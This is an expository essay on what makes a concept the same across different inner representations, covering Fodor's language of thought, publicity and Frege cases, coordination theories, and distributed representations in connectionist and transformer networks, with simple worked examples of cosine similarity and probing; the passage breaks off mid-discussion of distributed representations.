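# Whether a concept stays the same across different internal representations, in minds and in neural networks

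## What it means for a concept to stay the same

A concept is whatever in a mind or neural network lets it think about or respond to a kind of thing as that kind. Philosophers and psychologists commonly treat concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. A person who thinks that dogs bark uses a concept of dogs and a concept of barking, and can use both again in other thoughts. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks speak of concepts in much the same way. Both groups assume that the same concept can occur in different thoughts and on different days. It is less obvious what makes it the same concept each time, because the inner events that accompany it vary a great deal.

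Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, and a language model (a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next) all use the word "dog". When Ruth hears the word, she pictures a small terrier. Omar pictures a wolfhound on Monday and nothing at all on Tuesday. In the model, the word goes with an activation vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of the network's units at one point in its processing, and that list differs from sentence to sentence. Most people would still say that Ruth and Omar are both thinking about dogs, and many researchers would say that the model has a concept of a dog. Something has to stay constant for those statements to be true, but there is no agreement on what it is.

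Part of the disagreement concerns what sort of thing a concept is. In *Concepts*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe three main options: a mental representation (an inner item that stands for something), an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. On the abilities view, Ruth's concept might be her ability to tell dogs from other things and draw conclusions about them, with no inner picture or word behind it. Cognitive scientists mostly prefer mental representations, as does Shea (2024) in an encyclopedia entry also called *Concepts*. Shea uses "concept" only for the representation itself, not for everything Ruth knows about dogs.

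*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept in a neural network as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Its examples include "a dog", but it also allows for concepts that match no human category. Because stability is part of this definition, the open question is whether a given network contains any such concepts, not whether they are stable.

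### Types and tokens

The usual vocabulary for sameness of this sort comes from counting words. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving his daughter a note that tells her to remember and then repeats "homework" three times. The note has two words in it, or four. It has two word types and four tokens, a token being a single occurrence of a type. Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the terms in 1906, with the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a printed page as his example. (Engineers use "token" for a chunk of text that a language model reads as one unit, which is a separate usage.)

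Mental states also divide into types and tokens. Omar's thought of a dog on Monday and his thought of a dog on Tuesday are two tokens, and the question is whether they belong to the same type. Liebesman notes that everyday talk allows for types of nearly everything. The answer is then trivially yes, because any two thoughts share some type, even if it is only one as broad as "thought that somebody had this week". A claim of sameness is therefore informative only if it specifies the type.

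Margolis and Laurence describe a dispute over whether concepts are mental representations. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract, argues that different people can mentally represent one concept in different ways, so the concept cannot be the representation. Defenders of mental representations reply that two thinkers can have separate tokens of one type of representation, much as two speakers can each produce the word "chair". This reply works if there is some standard for when two mental representations belong to the same type. Spelling more or less provides that standard for printed words, but there is no agreed equivalent for representations in different people's minds.

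### Vehicle, content and role

One possible standard is the vehicle, the inner item that does the representing. The philosopher Egan defines it as a physically realised state or structure that bears content. Ruth's terrier image could be a vehicle, and so could a symbol, a discrete inner item that, like a word, can recur unchanged in many thoughts. In a network, the vehicle might be an activation vector or some aspect of one. A second possible standard is the content, which is what the vehicle is about, here dogs. A third is the role the vehicle plays in inference and action. When Ruth thinks that there is a dog behind the gate, she expects barking and keeps her hand on her own side. When a language model has just processed "the dog", "barked" becomes a more likely next word.

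Either the content or the vehicle can change while the other stays the same. Omar's week is the ordinary case of a changing vehicle, at least if the image is the vehicle. He first pictured a wolfhound and later pictured nothing, but he was thinking about dogs both times. Ruth's image of a terrier is an example of the reverse, since the same image can serve a thought about dogs in general, terriers, or one terrier that she used to own.

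A concept can also keep its content while its role changes. Suppose Omar believes that hyenas are a kind of dog. He will draw some conclusions that Ruth would not, yet it seems right to say that he is wrong about dogs. If his concept covered both dogs and hyenas, he would not be mistaken. Shea takes a similar example from Tyler Burge, in which a person thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. The person's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, so a doctor can correct the error. According to most current theories of reference, Shea writes, a concept's relation to things in the world determines what it refers to, and the thinker's beliefs alone do not.

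The same idea allows content to differ even when everything inside the head is the same. In Hilary Putnam's example, two thinkers are alike in every inner respect, but one lives where H₂O fills the rivers and the other where a different substance does, so their thoughts are about different substances. Similarly, Ruth could have a duplicate on a planet where the barking pets look exactly like ours but belong to an unrelated species. Both women picture a terrier-shaped animal and expect barking, but on Putnam's view only Ruth is thinking about dogs. A philosopher who places content wholly inside the head would deny that content can differ in such cases.

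Neural networks raise a similar problem. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* considers a vision model that might represent dogs or might represent only fluffy-looking things. If every dog in a set of photographs is fluffy and every fluffy thing is a dog, both hypotheses fit the model's behaviour on that set equally well. Distinguishing them requires a photograph of a hairless dog or a fluffy rug.

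Two vehicles in the same person's head can also have the same content. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, without realising that both were Venus. Ruth might likewise have one concept of the neighbour's friendly dog and another of the unseen animal that howls at night. If these are the same animal, her two concepts share a referent, but she doesn't use what she knows through one when she thinks with the other. If sameness of concept depended on reference alone, she would have a single concept, which fits badly with her surprise on learning that the dog is the animal that howls.

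Finally, a role can stay the same while the components that fill it change. Barez and colleagues describe networks in which different components come to carry out the same algorithm over the course of training.

Writing about neural networks often uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that it sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) starts from the input property, giving the example of a model that may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog". Barez and colleagues mean a geometric structure in the space of activation vectors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims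 to Generalise* (2026) includes neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. A narrower use reserves "feature" for one item in the set learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active items at a time. A researcher who reports that two models share a feature for dogs may therefore mean that both respond to dogs, or that both do so by the same internal arrangement, and the first claim is much easier to support.

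### Four ways for "dog" to vary

The case of Ruth, Omar and the model mixes several kinds of variation, and each needs its own evidence.

Omar's thoughts on Monday and Tuesday differ in occasion and context. So do the thoughts of someone who considers dogs as hunting companions and, an hour later, as pets for a small flat. Shea, who uses birds as his example, says that such thoughts may use the same concept, understood as a vehicle, while drawing on different "conceptions", his term for the information a thinker stores with a concept. The equivalent for the model is the word "dog" appearing in two different sentences.

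Inputs about the same thing can vary in format. A photograph of a dog, the written word "dog" and the French "chien" have almost nothing in common as inputs, and a mind or network might use one concept for all of them or several.

Ruth and Omar also differ as individuals. Two networks with the same design and training text can differ in this way too, because training starts from random numbers. The seed is the number that fixes these starting values, and training with a new seed generally produces a network with different numbers inside it.

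Last, there is change over time. Ruth at four years old and Ruth after veterinary school have very different stores of information about dogs. Networks change as they train, too. Barez and colleagues report that directions associated with particular meanings go on drifting for a while after the meanings have settled. They add that a probe works less well when researchers move it from one saved stage of training to another. (A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a passage concerns dogs, from activation vectors.)

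If a concept stays the same in one of these respects, that implies little about the others. Ruth's vehicle for dogs might stay exactly the same throughout her adult life, and so might Omar's, yet the two vehicles might have nothing in common.

### How one word gets many vectors

The model's case is unusual in that one can write down where the variation comes from. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a word starts out as a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Apart from any marking of position, the embedding of "dog" is the same in every sentence. Each layer of the network then adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

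$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ brings in from other positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the layer computes from the vector at the word's own position. The attention terms depend on the surrounding words, so "dog" has a different vector after "guide" than after "hot".

A word's embedding stays the same across contexts, but it follows the word's spelling rather than the concept. The word "dog" starts with the same embedding in "hot dog" and "guide dog", while "chien", the French word for dog, starts with a different one. Barez and colleagues make a related point about the word "bank". Context may have to settle whether the word concerns money or a river, but once it has, they expect the concept of a financial institution to remain sufficiently stable from one context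 to the next. That stability would have to appear in the vectors computed after the embedding.

Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point the same way. One multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. Real activation vectors can have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the method. For (3, 4) and (4, 3):

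$$\frac{3\times 4 + 4\times 3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+3^2}} = \frac{24}{5\times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (4, 3).

A cosine similarity of 0.96, such as that between (3, 4) and (4, 3), may not mean that two representations are nearly the same. If "dog" in two sentences scores 0.96 and "dog" against "cat" scores 0.95, the first score is poor evidence of anything specific to dogs. The calculation is also meaningful only if the entries of the two vectors correspond. They do when both vectors come from the same place in one network, but the first unit of one network has no particular connection with the first unit of another trained from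 a different seed. Two such networks could be in the same state with their units numbered differently, so that one gives (3, 4) and the other (4, 3), and 0.96 would then understate the match.

Whole vectors may be the wrong thing to compare. A direction is a line through the space of activation vectors, and researchers suppose that some property varies along it. To score a vector on a direction, one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both score 7 on the direction (1, 1), but they score −1 and 1 on (1, −1). If (1, 1) were the direction for dogs and (1, −1) the direction for danger, then (3, 4) could represent a sleeping dog and (4, 3) an attacking dog. The two vectors would be different but have the same dog score.

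A score of this kind, or a successful probe, shows that the information can be read from the representation, but not that the network uses it. That depends on the representation's role in the network, so Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it.

### What depends on the answer, and five views of it

Psychologists need concepts to be the same in some sense across people. A law such as "people who think that a dog is dangerous keep away from it" applies to both Ruth and Omar only if both have the concept of a dog. Also, as Shea puts it, something must be shared when people communicate. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, a researcher who labels a direction "dog" using one set of sentences usually wants to apply the label to others. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for one model,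 task or body of text may not carry over to another.

Five views of what stays the same run through the debate:

- The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that it is an inner symbol, which recurs unchanged whatever images happen to accompany it.
- On the distributed view, the vehicle is a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also helps to represent other things, and the patterns for dogs on different occasions are alike without being identical.
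- For theorists of similarity spaces, a concept is a position relative to other concepts, so Ruth and Omar agree on dogs if both place them close to wolves and far from teapots.
- Some psychologists deny that any stored item recurs, and hold that people put a concept together afresh each time out of what the situation calls for.
- Many interpretability researchers take a concept to be a direction in a network's activation space, one that stays put while the rest of the vector changes with the context.

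## One inner symbol behind many mental images

Fodor held that an unchanging symbol lies behind whatever Ruth and Omar picture when they think about dogs. The problem he wanted it to solve is much older, and its standard example is a triangle. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that general words stand for general ideas. He thought a general idea of a triangle could not be right-angled or oblique, or have sides in any particular proportion, but had to be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied in 1710 that he could form no such idea. He took ideas to be much like images, and any pictured triangle has angles of some particular size.

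Berkeley instead let one particular image stand for a whole class. A geometer can draw a right-angled triangle with two equal sides and use it to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The proof covers every triangle because no step relies on the right angle or the equal sides. David Hume agreed, and added in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the same image can stand for several different classes. An image of an equilateral triangle will serve for thoughts about equilateral triangles, all triangles, or all figures. According to Hume, these thoughts differ in the habit that goes with each word. Someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and declares that the three angles of any triangle are equal will soon think of other triangles that show the mistake.

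Berkeley and Hume had already separated the concept from the image, but they explained concepts using only images, attention and habit. Fodor added a second kind of representation that is not an image.

### The argument from images

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that thinking is computation over representations in the brain. These representations have grammatical structure, much as sentences do, and the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. Philosophers call this inner system of symbols Mentalese. One rival was the theory that people think in images. Fodor's case against it, combined with what Berkeley and Hume had already noticed, runs as follows:

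1. People can think the same thought while they picture different things, or nothing.
2. One image can accompany many different thoughts.
3. If using a concept simply were having a certain image, the same thought would always come with the same image, and the same image with the same thought.
4. So using a concept is not the same as having a certain image.
5. Something must make a thought about dogs differ from a thought about terriers.
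6. The best candidate is a symbol that occurs whenever the concept is in use, whatever images come with it.

Omar's week supports the first premise. People with aphantasia, who report that they cannot form visual images at will, support it more strongly because they think about dogs without difficulty. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because "image" can mean an experience or a picture-like representation in the brain, and a person without the experience might still have the representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* defines imagery as an experience that resembles perception and leaves open whether picture-like representations cause it.

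Fodor's best-known examples concern the second premise. Burnston (2020) describes one of them in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*. Suppose that to think "John is tall" is to have an image of a tall John. The image will also show John as fat or thin, and as standing or lying down, so nothing in it singles out his height. Another example, which goes back to Wittgenstein, is that a picture of a man climbing a hill could equally be a picture of a man sliding down it. Without a further description to settle which it is, the picture can't be true or false. Fodor wrote that "[p]ictures aren't the kind of things that can have truth-values" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*). The thought that John is tall does have a truth-value, so the picture can't be the whole thought.

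Fodor later added that images cannot express "not" or "all". An image of an empty garden would fit the thought that there is no dog in it just as well as the thought that there is no cat.

Fodor still accepted that people have mental images. He cited experiments in which people mentally traced an imagined figure and answered questions about it. They did worse when they answered by pointing at visual targets than when they answered aloud, which suggests that the task was already using some of their visual capacity. When the questions were about words they had heard, they did worse answering aloud than pointing. Fodor held that thinkers use images "under a description". Ruth's image of a terrier helps her think about dogs in general only because a symbol specifies that dogs in general are the topic.

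### Publicity

Fodor listed five conditions that any theory of concepts must meet in *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998). The most relevant here is publicity, the requirement that different people can have literally the same concept. According to the passage Aydede (1998) quotes in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, two people share a concept when they have tokens of the same concept type, and the standard for sameness must not be so strict that nearly every token has its own type.

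Images fail this test. If Ruth's concept were her image of a terrier, Omar would not have it, and Ruth might lose it when she got a different dog.

Fodor's main target was a more popular theory, on which the inferences a concept takes part in determine which concept it is. Ruth the vet infers from "this is a dog" that the animal has 78 chromosomes. Omar, who believes hyenas are dogs, makes inferences she would reject. If every inference counts, Ruth and Omar have different concepts, and so do almost any two people. A defender can say that only essential inferences count, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". That requires a principled distinction between inferences that hold because of what a concept means and those that hold because of facts about the world. Fodor, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, denied that there is such a distinction. Another defence is to require only that people's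 concepts be similar. Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Paul Churchland's version of this proposal.

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives the usual reason for insisting on sameness, which is that psychological generalisations have to apply to different people. One of his examples is that people who believe something is a dog tend to believe that it is an animal. Aydede adds that some philosophers reject this picture and think that explanations of behaviour do not require identical beliefs.

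Even if publicity is a fair demand, it supports shared content more than shared symbols. Ruth and Omar would satisfy the generalisation about dogs and animals if each had some representation about dogs, whether or not the same symbol occurred in both heads. Publicity is still a good reason not to count a person's images or all their beliefs as part of the concept.

### Why parts must keep their meaning

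Composition provides a better argument for symbols. Suppose that Ruth has often thought about brown dogs and black cats but never about brown cats. She will still easily understand somebody who mentions a brown cat. The obvious explanation is that "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat", and Ruth can combine it with her existing concept of a cat. If "brown" contributed one thing beside "dog" and something unrelated beside "cat", she couldn't work out what a brown cat was from what she already knew.

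Someone with concepts of 100 qualities and 1,000 kinds of thing can form 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 simple combinations from only 1,100 parts. Longer thoughts multiply the number again, giving too many combinations for anyone to have learned one at a time.

Symbols suit this work because one can move a symbol from one complex representation to another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of a red dog. One can easily take the word "red" out of the phrase, but in the picture the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.

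Fodor used the same requirement to argue against the theory that a concept is a prototype, a summary of what typical members of a category are like. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is grey, but a typical pet fish is an orange goldfish, so the prototype of a pet fish can't be derived from the prototypes of a pet and a fish. Fodor concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts combine in a way that prototypes don't. He and Zenon Pylyshyn also used composition to argue against neural-network models of the mind.

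One difficulty is that a word's contribution to meaning seems to depend on the words around it. A brown dog has a brown coat, brown eyes are brown only in the iris, and a brown loaf may be brown all the way through. Fodor's defenders can answer that "brown" contributes the same colour each time, and that we use our knowledge of dogs, eyes and bread to work out which part is brown. Another reply is that the contribution varies according to a fixed rule, as with "I", which always refers to whoever is speaking.

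Both replies leave something constant, though in the second it is a rule rather than a fixed content. Composition in the strict sense requires only that the content of a complex thought follow from the contents of its parts and how they combine. The vehicle for "brown" need not have exactly the same form on every occasion. A discrete, repeatable symbol would be a very simple explanation of Ruth's success with brown cats, but to prove that she has one, Fodor would have to rule out every other mechanism that gives the same results.

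### Atomism and the connection to the world

If a concept of dogs isn't an image, a set of inferences or a prototype, it needs some other source of content. Fodor's answer combines two claims, which Horsey (2006) separates clearly in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*. The first is that concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure. The concept DOG (philosophers put the names of concepts in capitals) does not contain ANIMAL or BARKS, although BROWN DOG does contain BROWN and DOG. The second is that a concept's content consists entirely in a lawful connection between the mind and the world.

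In *Concepts*, Fodor defines atomism as more than a lack of structure. According to Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, Fodor also holds that having one concept never requires having any other. This is a further claim, because a symbol with no parts could still get its content from its links to other symbols. On that theory, a person whose symbol had no link to ANIMAL would not have the concept DOG, whereas for Fodor the person would have it if the symbol had the right connection to dogs.

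In outline, the connection is causal. Dogs tend to cause Ruth's DOG symbol to occur, and this is no accident but a matter of law. The trouble is that other things cause it too. At dusk a fox sometimes makes Ruth think "dog". If the symbol meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog or fox at dusk", and she would never be wrong. Fodor's solution is to ask which causal connection depends on the other:

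- Foxes trigger the symbol only because they look like dogs. If dogs had no tendency to trigger it, foxes would not trigger it either.
- Dogs do not trigger it because of foxes. If Ruth had better eyesight, foxes would stop triggering it and dogs would carry on as before.

The fox connection depends on the dog connection and not the reverse, so the symbol means dogs and the fox is a mistake.

A critic can apply the same test to appearances. Ruth recognises dogs by how they look, so if dog-like appearances stopped triggering the symbol, dogs might stop triggering it too. In that case the symbol might mean a certain look, much as a vision model might respond to fluffiness rather than to dogs. Fodor replies that no single look matters this much, because Ruth can also detect a dog by its bark, its paw prints, what a neighbour tells her, and endless other signs. The signs she relies on change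 as she learns, but the animal she detects with them stays the same. An objection that is harder to answer is that the account seems circular. It is supposed to explain why the symbol means dogs by saying that foxes trigger it only because dogs do, and not the reverse. But it seems natural to explain that dependence by saying that the symbol means dogs.

The account is appealing because it lets people share a concept even when they differ in what they know and believe. A child who knows three facts about dogs and a breeder who knows thousands can both have a symbol with the right connection, and Omar's belief about hyenas does not stop him from having one too. A person can also have the concept without being good at recognising dogs. In a 2004 paper on what it is to have a concept, Fodor complained that cognitive psychologists routinely treat the ability to tell dogs from other things as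 the test. He called such approaches pragmatist and contrasted them with an older view, which he traced to Descartes, that thought comes first and abilities such as sorting depend on it.

### Does it have to be a single symbol?

The argument from images shows that a resembling picture is not enough, but it doesn't show that a symbol supplies what is missing. Hume filled that gap with a habit, and a theorist who takes concepts to be abilities could fill it with Ruth's ability to reason about dogs. *Images and thinking*, a critique of the case against images as a medium of thought, describes the usual story as moving from the failure of images to a language of thought modelled on the machine languages of computers, but that step needs separate support.

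Fodor's support came from his view of inference. Burnston explains that Fodor considered computation the only known process that is both physical and genuinely inference. A computer can draw a conclusion because it responds to the form of its symbols. It gets from "Rex is a dog" and "dogs bark" to "Rex barks" by matching the two occurrences of "dog". If Omar learned on Monday that Rex is a dog and hears on Tuesday that dogs bark, he can put the two together at once. His wolfhound image would not explain this, because it was gone by Tuesday, but a stored symbol that he used again that day would.

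This is a good argument that something links a person's thoughts over time, but a repeated symbol is only one way to provide the link. A library catalogue can record that two books have the same author by putting the same number on both entries, or by giving them different numbers and adding a cross-reference. Omar's brain might likewise have several representations of dogs, perhaps one for conversation and another for recognising animals, with some process that passes information between them. He would reason in much the same way without a single symbol behind all his thoughts about dogs.

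Fodor's theory of content also slightly weakens the argument from images. It allows a symbol to mean dogs without resembling them, because dogs are causally connected to it. A mental image could get its content in the same way. Suppose Ruth's terrier image occurred reliably in response to dogs of all breeds and took part in all her reasoning about dogs. By the causal test it would be about dogs, even though it looked like one breed. Fodor could reply that the image was now working as a symbol and that its shape was irrelevant, which seems right. But then pictures fail to be concepts only if they have to get their content by resemblance. Someone who has always pictured the same terrier could have an image as the vehicle of her concept, but this doesn't work as a general theory because what people picture varies and some people picture nothing.

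Burnston raises a different objection, that mental images serve no purpose if Fodor is right about symbols. He illustrates it with a puzzle about weights and pulleys from Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon. In their analysis, a program that works from a list of sentences needs 138 search steps to find the ratio of two weights, compared with seven for a program that works from a diagram. Fodor's theory conflicts with the natural explanation that people picture the pulleys to reduce search in the same way. In this theory, a system of sentence-like symbols has to build the image and then read it under a description. Burnston argues that the system must already have all the useful information that the image contains, arranged in the form that the solver needs, so it could pass the information on without building the image.

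Burnston favors the view that some mental processes use sentence-like symbols, some use perceptual representations and some use both. He cites evidence that people learn perceptual representations that feed directly into their judgments about what category a thing belongs to. If he is right, Ruth might sometimes judge that an animal is a dog without Fodor's symbol determining her judgment. She could still use the symbol to reason about the animal afterwards.

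### When are symbols in two heads the same?

So far the symbol has done best within a single head. Publicity requires Ruth and Omar to have the same concept as well, and Aydede argues that Fodor cannot provide this. On Fodor's account a concept has two parts, the thing it refers to and the type of Mentalese symbol that refers to it. Aydede writes the symbol as #dog# and the concept as a pair:

$$\text{DOG} = \langle \text{dogs},\ \#\text{dog}\#\rangle$$

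To share this concept, Ruth and Omar must have mental symbols that refer to the same thing and are of the same type. Both symbols refer to dogs, so the first condition is easily met. The second requires a standard for when symbols in two people's heads are of the same type, and Aydede considers three such standards.

The standard might be content, so that two symbols match if they are about the same thing. This works for Ruth and Omar, but content alone can't be enough, because the pair includes the symbol type precisely to separate concepts that refer to the same thing, such as Ruth's concepts of the friendly dog next door and of the unseen animal that howls.

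Two inner symbols might count as the same if they share a physical form, as is more or less the case for printed letters. Ruth and Omar would then need matching arrangements of neurons to share a symbol for dogs. Aydede thinks such a match is extremely unlikely and says that almost everyone in the field agrees.

The remaining option is functional role, by which two symbols match if they have the same causes and effects inside their owners. Some passages in *Concepts* suggest that Fodor chose this option. But part of the functional role of Ruth's symbol is that it tends to lead to her symbols for animals, barking and chromosomes. Omar's symbol has other tendencies, so Fodor's objection to inferential theories of meaning also applies to his own symbols.

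A defender of Mentalese might reply that its symbols have a spelling that doesn't depend on what their owners believe, just as two printed copies of "dog" are the same word even if one reader knows far more about dogs than the other. Aydede answers that nobody has explained what this spelling would be. If it is physical shape, people need the same neural shapes to share a symbol after all. If it is causal role, the differences between Ruth and Omar matter again. The reply is coherent, since all humans could in principle inherit a fixed neural code, but without some evidence of such a code it doesn't explain what makes two people's symbols the same.

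Fodor could also retreat to the view that people share contents but carry them in private symbols. Ruth and Omar would both think about dogs, each with a symbol that kept its form from day to day. This seems a perfectly good account of those two, but it gives up the claim that they have literally the same concept. Aydede points out that it also undercuts one of Fodor's own arguments, since he had rejected rival theories because they made concepts impossible to share.

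### Two concepts of one thing

Frege cases, named after the philosopher Gottlob Frege, are a problem for the retreat to shared content. In these cases, someone has two concepts of one thing without realising it, as the Babylonian astronomers did with Venus. *Lessons in Mentalese* (1998), a review of Fodor's book in Times Higher Education, gives the example of Lois Lane, who can believe, without being irrational, that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks. Superman is Clark Kent and groundhogs are woodchucks, so in terms of reference alone she believes that one man both adores and loathes the same animals.

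Fodor has a neat explanation for what happens within Lois's head. She has two symbols for the man, and her reasoning responds to a symbol's form, not to what it refers to. She therefore can't use information stored under one symbol when she thinks with the other. The same explanation applies to Ruth's surprise at learning that the neighbour's dog is the animal that howls.

Many Frege cases involve more than one person, though. Aydede imagines people in danger who run in a certain direction because they believe Superman is there. If they had believed only that Clark Kent was there, they would have run somewhere else. "People feel safer when they believe Superman is near" is a true generalisation, but it becomes false if "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". The two names refer to the same person, so shared content can't explain the difference. Differences between symbols could explain it, but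 only if the frightened people have symbols of the same type, and Fodor has no standard for deciding whether they do.

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor accepted Frege cases as exceptions to the laws of psychology. Oedipus wanted to avoid marrying his mother, but he married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. For Fodor, this case does not refute the law that people try to bring about what they want. Oedipus may well be an exception, but it is less plausible that everybody who runs towards Superman is one, because ordinary people easily and correctly predict such behaviour.

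The philosopher Andrea Onofri argued in 2016 that publicity and the usual treatment of Frege cases conflict in any theory of concepts, not only Fodor's. For example, Ruth's neighbour, who owns the dog, knows that it howls at night and has one concept of it. He and Ruth seem to share a concept when they chat about the friendly dog, and again when she complains about the howling animal and he apologises for it. But if his concept is identical to each of hers, then hers are identical to each other, and her surprise can't be explained. One could deny that he shares either concept with her, or say that he actually has two, but neither answer fits how easily they understand each other.

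### Links between thoughts

Some philosophers respond that two thoughts involve the same concept because of a link between them, rather than because each contains a matching item.

Within one person, the link between two thoughts about the same thing affects what the person can infer from them. Suppose that Ruth thinks "the neighbour's dog is in the garden" and then "the neighbour's dog bites". She can conclude, without a further premise, that something in the garden bites. If her second thought had been "the animal that howls bites", she would also have needed to know that the animal that howls is the neighbour's dog. In *Semantic Relationism* (2007), Kit Fine calls the relation in the first case "coordination". The two thoughts not only represent the same dog but also represent it as the same.

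A follower of Fodor will say that a repeated symbol explains the link. Coordination theorists treat the link as basic and a repeated symbol as at most one way of setting it up, as a repeated author number is in the catalogue. Saul Kripke's example of Paderewski suggests why form alone isn't enough. Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and later of a politician named Paderewski, and wrongly assumes that they are two people. He uses one name but doesn't connect what he knows about the pianist with what he knows about the politician. Fodor replied that Peter has two Mentalese symbols behind the one spoken name. That may be true, but the evidence for a second symbol is that Peter doesn't make the connection.

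Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter extend the idea from one thinker to many. In *Normative Concepts* (2014), they argue that people can share a concept without matching beliefs or ways of picking out what it refers to. People share it by belonging to a continuing tradition of thought and talk, in which each person takes the others to be speaking of the same thing. Because Ruth and Omar treat each other's remarks about dogs as being on a common topic, Ruth corrects Omar when he mentions hyenas. Otherwise, she might decide that he was talking about something else. *Shared Modes of Presentation* (2019), by Simon Prosser, makes the related proposal that shared words help make it transparent to two people that they are thinking of the same thing. Neither account needs a standard for matching symbols between people, so Aydede's objection does not arise.

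Linking also accounts better for the neighbour's case. His concept can be linked to both Ruth's concept of the friendly dog and her concept of the howling animal, even though she has not connected the two herself. But such a link is not identity, because if his concept were identical to both of hers, hers would be identical to each other. Saying that two people "have literally the same concept" then becomes a loose way of saying that their thoughts are suitably connected, which is less than Fodor asked for.

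People who have never been in contact are a harder case for this approach. Two communities on separate continents might each have lived with dogs for thousands of years, with no words, visitors or history in common. People in both avoid dogs they think are dangerous. A psychologist would want one generalisation to cover them all, but no tradition or conversation connects their thoughts. Because they have only the animal itself in common, a coordination theorist has to appeal to content here. On Fodor's account, a causal connection to dogs gives their thoughts the same content without any link between the thinkers.

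## Patterns of activity instead of stored symbols

A repeated symbol would explain how Ruth, who knows about brown dogs and black cats, understands a mention of a brown cat. In the 1980s, some psychologists and computer scientists argued that a thinker can do this without repeated symbols. Their approach, connectionism, models the mind as a network of simple units loosely based on neurons. Each unit has a level of activity and excites or inhibits other units through connections of different strengths.

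The simplest way to put concepts into such a network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. Their alternative is a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over units that many concepts share. A unit that responded only to dogs would be somewhat like Fodor's symbol, since the same item would recur whenever the network represented a dog. A distributed pattern for dogs might include one unit that also responds to wolves and another that also responds to sofas, and no single unit in it would mean "dog". Designers do not have to choose these patterns by hand. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, examined how a network could learn them.

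### Where a concept is when nobody is using it

A conventional computer keeps data at an address where a program can find it, even when no program is using it. But according to Hinton and colleagues, a distributed pattern doesn't exist anywhere when it isn't active. The network stores only the strengths of its connections, which bring back the rest of a pattern when part of it is activated. When someone hears barking through a wall, for example, the units that respond to the sound excite others until the whole dog pattern is active. Each connection contributes to many patterns, so the network doesn't store the dog pattern in any one place.

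If Omar's brain works like this, it built a pattern on Monday and again on Tuesday, perhaps from different starting points, rather than retrieving something it had stored. The two patterns could still be identical, because networks of this kind tend to settle into certain stable patterns, but nothing guarantees this the way ink on a card does. Hinton and colleagues accept that this also leaves no sharp line between remembering and plausible guessing. A pattern can be stable because it has occurred before, or because the network has combined what it learned from several other patterns, and the person may be unable to tell which.

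Shared connections also allow new learning to disturb old learning. Many children say "went" correctly at first, then say "goed" for a while, and later go back to "went". Smolensky (1988) explains this with a network model by Rumelhart and McClelland. A young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and the connections that produce "went" work well enough for those. As the child learns more regular verbs, these connections compete with strong new ones that favour "-ed", and correcting them takes a lot of practice. The model explains the lapse without supposing any change to a separate entry for "go". However, "goed" doesn't settle the matter, because a believer in stored rules can answer that a new "-ed" rule temporarily overrides the old one.

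### How units can serve many concepts

A network can mix up concepts that share units. Hinton and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a network that links the spellings of words to components of their meanings through a layer of middle units. Each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as all those that begin with "ca". When active, it supports every component of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. The word "cat" activates several middle units, and a component becomes active only if all of them support it. The components of "cat" always meet this condition, while other components meet it only by chance.

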